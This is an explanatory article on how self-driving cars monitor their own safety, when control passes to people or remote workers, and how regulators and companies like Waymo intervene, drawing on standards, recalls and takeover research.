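# Self-driving cars: from safety monitoring and human baselines to decisions about human intervention

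## What is monitored in a self-driving car, and who can intervene?

A self-driving car can do all of the driving, for at least part of a trip, without anyone supervising it. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system (ADS). Some of these cars are robotaxis with no driver aboard; Waymo, owned by Alphabet, has several thousand of them in American cities. Others are private cars that can, for instance, drive themselves through a motorway traffic jam and hand control back once the traffic clears.

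Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. In J3016, the driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

Four things can be monitored in a self-driving car. The software may check the user, mainly to see whether a person who is supposed to be ready is ready. A person or the software has to watch the driving environment, including other vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings. The vehicle also has to be monitored for faults such as a sticking brake, which can pull it to one side. Finally, the driving system's own performance has to be monitored, by the driver in a car with driver assistance and by the ADS in a self-driving one. Companies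 and regulators also collect data on crashes, traffic violations and breakdowns from whole fleets. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, calls this in-service monitoring.

### Who must act when the system fails?

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. When the concern is intervention, the levels are easier to read as describing who has to act when the system fails or reaches its limits, though people often read them as a scale of how capable the car is.

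| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who must act when it fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person |
| 1 | The person, while the system either steers or controls speed | The person, at once |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the person watches the road and supervises | The person, at once |
| 3 | The ADS, within set conditions | A person who has stayed ready, usually after a request |
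| 4 | The ADS, within set conditions | The ADS |
| 5 | The ADS, anywhere a human could drive | The ADS |

The person's role changes awkwardly between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the person is still the driver and has to catch the system's mistakes. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must remain "receptive". SAE International compares this to responding to a fire alarm, which people can do without having watched the alarm. The Level 3 user should take over when the car requests it, and also without a request if, for example, a front tyre bursts and the car lurches to the left. The user is not expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a wing mirror.

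Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system must always be able to reach a safe stop on its own, and the people inside are passengers. A Level 3 car may manage to pull over by itself when there is an empty hard shoulder, but it is not guaranteed to do so in every case, so the design still depends on a person. If that person never responds, a separate vehicle function may stop the car in its lane.

The levels describe individual features, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam function. They also describe roles that the manufacturer assigned, which no test of the car's behaviour can establish. A driver who reads a newspaper while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. A feature's level therefore indicates who is supposed to act but does not guarantee that they will.

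### Limits, handovers and stops

The "set conditions" in the table are the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. The boundary of the ODD is less sharp than this definition suggests. SAE International gives the example of a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature relies on its map and the car ahead, but if they stay faded for longer, it asks the human to take over. Someone had to decide how long the feature can drive without visible lines before it asks.

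That call is a transition demand, the term in British law for what SAE International calls a request to intervene and researchers often call a takeover request. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) has an unusually full account of what a good one involves. Anyone who might legally sit in the driving seat must be able to perceive it, including people with disabilities. The car must go on driving safely and legally while the person gets ready, give a second signal when the time is up, and cope safely if nobody takes the wheel. The period must be "long enough", and the Act attaches no number of seconds to that. (The official text of 12 June 2026 still marked these provisions as not in force.)

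When a trip cannot continue, the car or its user tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state, by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car might stop in a parking space or in the middle of a traffic lane. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), a preprint on what happens after such stops, points out that the condition is only the least risky one available at that moment and may not be safe. A person can also choose to end automated driving. Engineers call any end to automated driving, whether by the system or a person, a disengagement. A Level 3 system must disengage as soon as the user asks, but a Level 4 system may delay.

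People outside the car can intervene in two ways. In remote assistance, a distant worker gives information or advice while the ADS keeps steering and braking. For example, if the car stops at unannounced roadworks, the worker might draw a path around them. In remote driving, the worker operates the controls, and SAE International does not count this as driving automation. Under EU law, the European Commission's "remote intervention operator" may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes, tell it to pull over, or have it move to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h, but "shall not drive". At the UN, a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace a statement that the drafting group could not agree on definitions with one that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing.

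### From a measurement to the person who answers for it

An intervention in any of these forms depends on four things: a measurement, such as how far ahead the sensors can reliably see; a threshold at which something must happen; an action, such as slowing down; and an owner, the person or body that chose the threshold and can change it.

The party that makes a decision is often not the one that carries it out. When a car pulls over, the software acts on a value that an engineering team set months earlier. A remote worker who refuses to let a car proceed may be applying a company rule. British law tries to clarify who is responsible by naming two parties. An "authorised self-driving entity" would have general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the legal standard for self-driving, while a licensed operator would have to detect and respond to problems during journeys with nobody in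 charge on board.

The UN rules on automated driving, which governments voted on in June 2026, leave many decisions to manufacturers. The duties they set include audited safety management systems and continuous monitoring after deployment (UN News, 2026). In March, the co-chair of the drafting group told governments that the drafts depend more on such systems, in-service reporting and the safety case than on pass/fail criteria, according to a record published by GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a regulation contains few numbers, the manufacturer has to propose them and defend them to an authority. The regulation intended for type approval is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's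 parties object within six months.

The chain runs at three speeds.

- **Seconds, inside the car.** A self-check finds a fault in a radar sensor. The ADS of a Level 3 car slows down and issues a transition demand, following limits its developer set.
- **Seconds to minutes, between car and remote worker.** The sensors report an object in the lane that looks too large to drive over, and the car stops. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on.
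- **Days to months, for companies and regulators.** Reports accumulate of robotaxis passing stopped school buses. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), decides whether to investigate. On 9 November 2026 it opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), to find out whether a software fix from late 2025 had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo had declared that fix complete.

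### One rainstorm at three speeds

Suppose a Level 4 robotaxi is carrying a passenger along a 40 mph road when heavy rain sets in. The numbers here are invented. The car's sensors can reliably detect a pedestrian at 120 metres in dry weather, but the rain cuts this range to 55 metres. At 40 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at a modest 4 metres per second squared on the wet road needs about 49 metres to stop. To leave some margin, the developer requires the software to slow the car to 25 mph whenever the range drops below 60 metres. The stopping distance at 25 mph is about 21 metres, and the developer requires the car to park if the range drops below 30 metres. When worsening rain cuts the range to 28 metres, the car turns into a side street and stops. In a Level 3 car on a motorway, the same reading might have led to a transition demand instead.

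The rain eases, but water now lies across the street ahead and the software cannot judge its depth, so it sends pictures to a remote worker. Under the EU rules, a car may leave a minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Here the original cause is gone, but the water is a new reason to stay stopped. The worker has to weigh the risk of leaving the car where it is against the risk of moving it, then approve a detour or send someone to fetch the car. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for such stops, including local heavy rain and flooding. They consider errors by the remote worker "rather likely", since the worker may be looking after several vehicles at once with incomplete data, and after hours of having nothing to do. They expect fewer errors as experience grows.

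Meanwhile, thirty other cars in the same fleet have stopped around the city. No single car or remote worker can conclude that the service should shut down. That decision falls to the company, which can pause trips tonight and narrow the ODD tomorrow, and eventually to a regulator, which can ask why the cars were on the road.

Something similar happened to Waymo in 2026. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April, detected that the water might be impassable, and continued at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. The car had detected the hazard correctly, but its software slowed it down when it should have stopped it.

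Waymo restricted operations the same day in places and at times with a raised risk of flooding, and four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy and relied on tighter weather limits and updated maps in the meantime. This fleet-level rule about where cars could go substituted, imperfectly, for a decision the cars could not yet make themselves. In May, at least one Waymo stalled in deep water in Atlanta, and the company suspended service there and in five other cities.

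Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions and may pause service during intense rain or when flash floods are possible, but it gave no specific threshold. Two pauses in November 2026 suggest that the trigger can be quite different from one week to the next. On the 18th, the company stopped its Bay Area service during a storm that had already left a car blocking a flooded San Francisco junction, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. On the 23rd, it stopped at 4 a.m. because of a forecast, after days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A company can also intervene at the faster levels when necessary. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the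 company directed its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

Regulators can also intervene, though less selectively. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Under the British Act, a minister could suspend an authorisation on the suspicion that a vehicle had committed a traffic infraction, provided an enquiry would follow.

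### Better than which human, and when?

Comparisons with human drivers come up at every speed of the chain, and people use them to settle two separate questions.

One question, whenever control might change hands, is whether the person taking over would do better than the car at that moment. A passenger who has spent twenty minutes on the phone is still poorly prepared to drive when the sensors struggle, and rain that blocks a camera's view can also block the passenger's. SAE International therefore allows designers of Level 4 and 5 systems to have the system refuse a takeover by the user to reduce crash risk. The comparison is different for a remote worker, who may recognise an empty bag at a glance but sees the road only through the car's cameras, over a radio link.

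The other question is whether the fleet drives better than people do, on average, over many trips. Regulators need an answer before they let cars onto the road or leave them there. Waymo says that its cars outperform comparable human benchmarks. That could be true of a fleet whose software also drove a car into a flood, because a fleet can do better on average and still do worse in a few situations than nearly any attentive person would. Conversely, even if a fleet has a poor overall record, it may still be right for one of its cars not to hand control to a sleeping passenger.

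Legal texts differ on which human drivers a fleet should be compared with. The European Commission considers risk unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, which seems to mean ordinary drivers as they are. The British Act aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and separately for an improvement in overall road safety. The draft UN regulation would also require at least the level of a competent and careful driver, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Ordinary traffic includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a fleet could pass the European test and fail the other two.

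## How does the car decide that it can no longer drive safely?

An ADS depends on monitors to decide what one car should do at a given moment, because fleet averages can't determine that. These monitors are programs and circuits that run alongside the driving software and check whether it can still do its job.

Kröger and Brettin sort the reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre into three groups. The first covers failures within the ODD, such as a broken sensor, a software error or a lost radio link, along with sudden changes like flash ice or a bank of fog. The second covers reaching or crossing the limits of the ODD. The third covers anything the designers overlooked or underestimated. Developers cannot write a specific check for a hazard they did not think of, so they combine several kinds of monitor and rely on each to cover some of the others' gaps.

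### What each monitor measures and misses

The simplest checks look for hardware faults. They track voltages and temperatures, test whether each sensor and computer delivers its data on time, and compare duplicate parts. They will detect a dead radar, but not software that misreads sharp images from a working camera. Partial faults also complicate the decision, because a car that has lost one of its two power supplies drives as well as before but has no backup.

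ODD checks compare current conditions with the limits the car was designed for, so someone has to turn words like "heavy rain" into numbers. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) defines heavy rain as at least 0.77 cm per hour. It also combines sun angle, vehicle speed and rain into one condition, presumably because the three can be dangerous together even when none is dangerous alone. Other checks compare the car's speed with a limit, or the lane lines with a stored map.

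An ODD check can fail because the car misjudges the conditions, or because it judges them correctly but does not react. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) therefore has the developer argue separately that the car classifies road type and snowfall correctly and that a detected exit from the ODD really leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. A more fundamental problem is that the written ODD does not always match the conditions covered by the training data, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out, using camera-based aircraft landing as its test case. For example, light rain at dusk may be well inside a car's ODD even though the training data had hardly any cyclists in those conditions.

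Monitors of perception uncertainty try to measure how reliably the car perceives the road. The obvious measure is the confidence score that the software gives each object it detects, but an object it misses may have no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested how well confidence predicts such misses, using a public set of recorded drives called nuScenes and a standard detector for lidar (laser range) data. A frame counted as bad if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Low confidence was worse than chance at identifying the bad frames. The researchers think this is because busy scenes contain more objects to miss and more that get a high score.

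Another kind of monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far a scene, or the neural network's internal response to it, lies from the training data. Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume is unfamiliar but usually easy to avoid, while a grey car in fog may go undetected even though the monitor rates the scene as familiar. When Yatbaz and colleagues measured distance from known good frames, a bad frame was farther away than a good one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many of these monitors are themselves trained networks. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes them because a learned monitor would need its own training, safety evidence and even ODD.

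Finally, conflict measures ignore the state of the software and ask how close the car is to hitting something. The best known is time to collision (TTC):

TTC = *d* / (*v* − *u*)

Here *d* is the gap to the vehicle ahead, *v* is the car's own speed and *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead. A car doing 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a lorry doing 10, has a TTC of 3 seconds. The formula assumes that both vehicles keep their speed. If both are doing 20, the TTC is infinite even at a gap of 5 metres, where even light braking by the lorry would cause a crash. The formula is also of little use for a car in the next lane that is about to cut in. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for minimum safe distances, accounts for braking by assuming that the vehicle ahead might brake hard.

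### How well do they work?

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) compared these two measures with a learned monitor in simulation. They ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, through highway cut-ins and a four-way junction with crossing and turning traffic. Each monitor had to warn of any collision in the next three seconds. The learned monitor uses the messages passed between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software. Cheng and colleagues set every threshold on separate runs, aiming to flag either 5% or 1% of safe moments. The table gives the share of dangerous moments each monitor caught at these thresholds.

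| Monitor | Highway, 5% target | Highway, 1% target | Junction, 5% target | Junction, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 8.9% |
| RSS | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Learned monitor | 48.9% | 25.0% | 64.8% | 25.2% |

The learned monitor is clearly the best of these, but at the 1% setting it still misses three in four dangerous moments. Missing a moment is less serious than missing a crash, because the monitor has many moments before a crash in which to raise the alarm. Its median warning time was 2.8 seconds at the junction, where TTC's was 1.1 seconds, and 4.2 seconds on the highway. The highway figure makes the monitor look a little better than it is, because it exceeds the three-second window, so many of those warnings began at moments the study counts as safe.

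Yatbaz and colleagues took on a harder problem: detecting when the perception software misses an object, whether or not a crash is near. Their monitor, TRIM, summarises activity inside the detector over four successive frames. To catch half of the bad frames, those with a missed object, it had to flag 24% of the good ones, and to catch 95% it had to flag 76%. Bad frames made up 15% of the test set and about 18% of the frames flagged at the 95% setting, so an alert at that setting adds very little information. The researchers recommend TRIM as supplementary evidence, not as an alarm in its own right.

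*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better results for a monitor that checks the detector's confidence and consistency against written rules. It caught 29 of 31 silent failures, and no rule covered the two it missed. It also raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, but by the paper's own calculation, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 scenarios without a false alarm.

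### When does intervening do less harm?

No monitor here is close to perfect, so the car will have to act on probabilities. Suppose that, given all the readings, the probability of a real hazard is *p*. Call the harm from driving on into a real hazard *C*, the harm that remains if the car intervenes in time *R*, and the harm of a needless intervention *F*. Driving on when nothing is wrong does no extra harm. The expected harm of continuing is then *pC*, and the expected harm of intervening is *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*. The car should intervene when

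*pC* > *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *C* − *R*)

For example, using invented scores on an arbitrary scale of harm, driving into the hazard might score 100, pulling over onto a hard shoulder in time 5, and pulling over needlessly 1. The car should then pull over if the probability of a hazard is above 1/96, or about 1%. If there is no shoulder and the car would have to stop in a motorway lane, a needless stop might score 20 and a justified one 25, because other vehicles may run into it. The threshold is then 20/95, or about 21%.

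So the same reading can justify pulling over on one road and driving on along another. Yatbaz and colleagues make the same point about their monitor, whose threshold they would set by weighing the harm from missed errors against the harm from false alarms. The calculation is easy once those harms have values, but someone must first decide how bad a late passenger, a blocked bus and an injured cyclist are relative to one another. Engineering does not settle that question, and the people harmed by a needless stop are often outside the car.

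### Why the probabilities need to be calibrated

The rule compares *p* with a fixed number, so the monitor has to be calibrated, meaning that a hazard turns up in about 2% of the moments to which it assigns a 2% risk. A monitor can rank scenes perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every scene ten times its true risk, a car with a 1% threshold will pull over at a true risk of 0.1%. If it gives every scene a tenth of its true risk, the car will keep driving at a true risk of nearly 10%.

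TRIM gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, but the published rates imply that only about a quarter of the frames that scored above 0.5 had a missed object. With calibrated scores, more than half would have. The scores are probably too high because the researchers trained the monitor on a balanced mix of good and bad frames, which is a common way to teach a network about rare failures but inflates the scores. A monitor can also raise more false alarms than intended. The precision and detection rate that Cheng and colleagues report imply that their learned monitor flagged nearly 2% of safe moments in the highway test, though they had set it for 1%.

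The usual way to calibrate hazard scores is to group past predictions by score, count how often a hazard followed, and replace each score with the observed frequency. For rare hazards this takes a lot of driving. If one minute in 10,000 is hazardous, collecting 100 examples takes a million minutes, or almost 17,000 hours. A fleet of several thousand cars can drive that in a day or so, but a university group cannot. Even a large fleet will have too few examples of any particular combination of conditions, such as flash ice at a junction. More driving also can't show what would have happened if a car that pulled over had continued.

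### One hazardous minute in 10,000

Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 is hazardous, and a monitor catches 95% of hazardous minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. This monitor would be far better than anything in the two studies above. Over 10,000 minutes, it would still produce about 100 false alerts and an average of 0.95 true ones, so only 0.94% of its alerts would be real.

The monitor is still useful, because an alert raises the probability of a hazard 94-fold, from 0.01% to 0.94%. This is just below the 1% threshold for pulling over in the earlier example. A car that pulled over at every alert would do so about once every 100 minutes, nearly always when there was no hazard.

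Test results can hide this effect because researchers fill their tests with hazards. In Cheng and colleagues' test, three quarters of the junction runs ended in a collision, and 15% of all moments were dangerous. With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, 86% of the learned monitor's alerts were correct. If the monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates on a road where one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, about 0.3% of its alerts would be correct.

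A common way to reduce false alarms is to require that a signal persist. Suppose the invented monitor takes a second reading one second after the first, and the car reacts only if both are positive. If errors in the two readings were independent, the 100 false alerts would fall to 1 and the true alerts only from 0.95 to 0.90, so nearly half of the remaining alerts would be real. In practice the errors are not independent, because spray from a lorry that sets off the first reading, for example, is probably still there a second later. If half of the false alarms persist, 50 remain and fewer than 2% of alerts are real.

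A car travelling at 40 mph covers 18 metres during a one-second delay. Uber's engineers had built such a delay into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Cheng and colleagues measured the trade-off on a much shorter scale. In one version a single positive frame counted as an alert, and in another the monitor needed three in a row, which takes a tenth of a second longer. At the 1% setting on the highway, their percentages work out as follows:

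| | Collision runs flagged (of 25) | Safe runs flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| One positive frame | 21 | 30 |
| Three in a row | 16 | 19 |

Persistence removed about a third of the false alarms and about a quarter of the correct ones, which is a poor trade-off if a missed collision is much worse than a needless alert. The table also shows that a low false-alarm rate per moment can still produce false alarms in many runs. In runs that lasted about 20 seconds on average, a monitor set to flag 1% of safe moments flagged 30 of 50 safe runs.

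Developers also need persistence for the return to normal driving. In the rainstorm described earlier, the car slowed when its detection range fell below 60 metres. If the range then hovered between 58 and 62 metres, the car would keep slowing down and speeding up. Developers can prevent this by letting the car speed up again only when the range exceeds, say, 75 metres.

### Slow down, pull over, stop or ask?

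So far the car has had two options at a time. When it has more, the rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected harm. Here are the invented harm values again, with slowing down added.

| Action | Harm if the hazard is real | Harm if it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down | 40 | 0.1 |
| Pull over onto the hard shoulder | 5 | 1 |
| Stop in the lane | 25 | 20 |

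Slowing down is better than driving on once the probability of a hazard passes about 0.17%, and pulling over is better than slowing down once it reaches about 2.5%. An alert from the monitor that is right 0.94% of the time is therefore enough reason to slow down, but not to pull over. This is a large part of the argument for degraded driving, in which the car continues with reduced speed or functions. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews research on degraded driving and concludes that engineers should not treat a car after a fault as simply working or not working.

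If there is no shoulder, driving slowly is the better choice in the table until the probability of a hazard reaches 57%. The exact figure is not meaningful, but the overall result agrees with Kröger and Brettin's ranking. They consider stopping in a motorway lane generally unsafe because of the speed difference between the stopped car and the traffic, and stopping on the hard shoulder usually the least risky option. On urban and rural roads, the speed difference is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles. Some faults leave no choice; for example, a car that can no longer steer cannot reach the shoulder.

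The intuition behind stopping is that a stationary car cannot drive into anything. That covers only one kind of harm. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected cases from the press and public records:

- In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach, in the travel lanes of narrow streets, and could not move.
- During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as part of their safety response and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
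- In 2026 a robotaxi in Austin reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the scene.

A collection like this cannot show how often stops go wrong, because nobody reports the uneventful ones. It does show that a needless or badly placed stop can do serious harm, which the car's sensors may not measure. For example, a monitor that only tracks objects on a collision course would not detect that the car is blocking an ambulance. Moving to the roadside can also do harm. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) sensibly argues that a manoeuvre the car performs without analysing its surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", even if it happens to end well.

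Better monitors would solve only part of the problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines 30 test runs in which a monitored car failed to recover from a fault. Late or missing detection contributed to 9 of them. The paper mainly attributes the failures to the fallback controller, which could not always bring the car to safety in dense traffic. Similarly, the Waymo car in the San Antonio flood detected the water but only slowed down.

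Regulators have begun to specify what the fallback must be able to do. China's mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes during its minimal risk manoeuvre if the user does not respond, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would let the car reach a shoulder from the middle lane. At the UN, SAE International proposed guidance in April 2026 saying that every ADS that leaves its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A companion proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) noted that the draft regulation did not define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report a stop in one. Unless this changes, a company could count a stop across a ramp as a success.

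Kröger and Brettin suggest dealing with the problem before the trip starts. If stopping on a certain stretch of road would leave the car at an unacceptable risk, perhaps the ODD should exclude that stretch, even if the car can drive it well. This would rule out some long bridges and tunnels, and I expect few companies would voluntarily give up that coverage to avoid a situation that seldom arises.

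The remaining option is to ask a person, either the user or a remote worker, who may know something that the monitors do not measure. Because a person takes time to answer, asking makes sense only while the car can stay safe until the answer arrives. At 70 mph, the car travels 31 metres for every second that a Level 3 user takes to respond.

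## How much warning does a person need to take over?

A Level 3 user may be watching a film when the car signals them to take over. The most detailed rules for this handover are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations' treaty records. It originally capped the speed at 60 km/h, and a revision raised the cap to 130 km/h in January 2023. Four later supplements cover lane changes and electromagnetic interference, among other things, and their summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) mention no change to the timing of handovers.

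### From the first signal to a standstill

The manufacturer must declare which types of situation trigger a transition demand. Some are known in advance, such as the exit where the user's route leaves the motorway. Others come up on the way, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, and the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects them. It must also issue one immediately if it detects a fault that keeps it from meeting the regulation. The user can also trigger a demand by unfastening the seat belt, leaving the seat for more than a second, or pressing a pedal or the indicator firmly enough.

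The table shows what happens if the user then does nothing. The distances are for a car that holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the upper limit for a minimal risk manoeuvre.

| Time after the demand starts | What the car does | Distance covered at 60 km/h | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal, adds sound or vibration, and stops films and other entertainment on its own screens | 0 m | 0 m |
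| 4 seconds at the latest | Intensifies the warning, which must now include vibration | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 167 m | 361 m |
| About 14 seconds (from 60 km/h) or 19 seconds (from 130 km/h) | Comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

The car may slow down while it waits for the user to take over, but it should not stop unless something like a blocked lane forces it to. Only the car's own screens go blank, so the user can keep using a phone or reading a novel.

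The ten seconds are a minimum, and a manufacturer may set a longer wait. The car may start the manoeuvre sooner only after a severe failure, such as power loss, brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The manufacturer must list these failures in advance, and losing a single sensor does not normally count.

When the car knows about an event in advance, the regulation requires it to issue the demand early enough that it can stop before the event even if nobody responds. Under the table's assumptions, a car doing 130 km/h would have to issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit.

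Unplanned events are different because the car may not detect them that far ahead. The regulation requires the sensors to reach at least 46 metres ahead at a top speed of 60 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. A car covers those distances in 2.8 and 4.2 seconds. A lorry standing in the lane could therefore come into view with less than half of the ten seconds left. Here the car may not rely on the user at all. It must be able to stop behind a blocked lane by itself, and it must brake hard or swerve in an emergency whatever the user is doing. (For other conflicts, the regulation offers a model of an attentive driver as guidance on what the car should manage.)

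Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is the best-known system of this kind on sale to private buyers. Germany's motor transport authority approved it for speeds up to 60 km/h in December 2021 and up to 95 km/h in December 2024. At 95 km/h a car travels 264 metres in ten seconds, but the regulation requires its sensors to reach only about 83 metres, or 3.1 seconds of driving. The ten-second handover is therefore useful mainly for problems the car can handle only for a while, such as worsening rain or fading lane lines.

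### Is anyone available to respond?

The car must also check that the user is able to respond. It must detect at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or a touch on the controls. If it detects fewer than two, it must warn the user immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

If a user blinks, turns to look out of the window and then loses consciousness, the car could take 30 seconds to classify the user as unavailable, warn for another 15, and wait 10 more after the transition demand before starting to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. A manufacturer can use shorter intervals and has to justify those it chooses. The car is still driving itself throughout, so the delay does harm only if the car needs a person during that time, which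 it can't predict.

When a user takes hold of the wheel after a demand to take over, the car gives up control only if it also confirms that the user is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road ahead. Blinking is not enough, because it shows only that the user is awake. The user can also override the car by steering firmly enough, or by holding the wheel and braking harder than the car does. A camera can establish where a person is looking, but it is much harder to establish whether they have understood a hazard, such as a van about to pull out from the next lane.

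### Touching the wheel and driving well

Researchers have been timing takeovers for years, mostly in simulators, but they disagree on when to stop timing. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two conventions. Some studies stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The review uses the second convention, partly because the time to physical readiness varies little between scenarios. Reaching for the wheel may be close to a reflex, so a driver who does it quickly in an easy test will probably do it quickly in a hard one too, even before working out what to do next.

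The usual reference for takeover times is a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. It found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 takeover cases, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers on real roads have appeared faster, averaging 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Those drivers were probably professionals who were watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a passenger absorbed in a film could take over.

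Takeover times also depend on how much warning people get. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, drivers took over after an average of 2.07 seconds when given a 3-second warning and 3.47 seconds when given an 11-second warning. Some of the short times in the literature therefore result from time pressure, which the review associates with overreactions and poorer driving. A 2-second average from an urgent test does not prove that people need only 2 seconds.

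Many experiments with distracted drivers have used a warning of seven seconds. Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation with that much warning, and Eriksson and Stanton concluded in 2017 that it may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. In the studies tabulated in Liang and colleagues' review, the suggested warnings range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, they leave drivers 6 seconds after their first deliberate input, more than twice the takeover time itself. This average partly reflects which warnings the researchers tested, because in eight of the eleven studies the suggested warning was at least as long as the longest one tested.

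In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 people each take over nine times on a simulated motorway with a 100 km/h limit, while doing memory tasks of varying difficulty in varying traffic. The request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to get past. The researchers timed the stages of each takeover separately, recording when the driver pressed the button for manual control, looked at the road and made a first deliberate input. They also recorded how sharply the driver steered and braked and how close the car came to a collision.

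They then tested how well two factors predicted each result. Situational awareness covers how alert drivers were and how much they had been glancing at the road. Spare capacity is the gap between what drivers felt able to do and what the task demanded. Adding situational awareness to a model based on drivers' age, experience and style reduced its error in predicting the button press by 9%, while adding spare capacity made no significant difference. For the first deliberate input, spare capacity reduced the error by 12% and situational awareness by 6%. Spare capacity also had the larger overall effect on how well people drove during the takeover.

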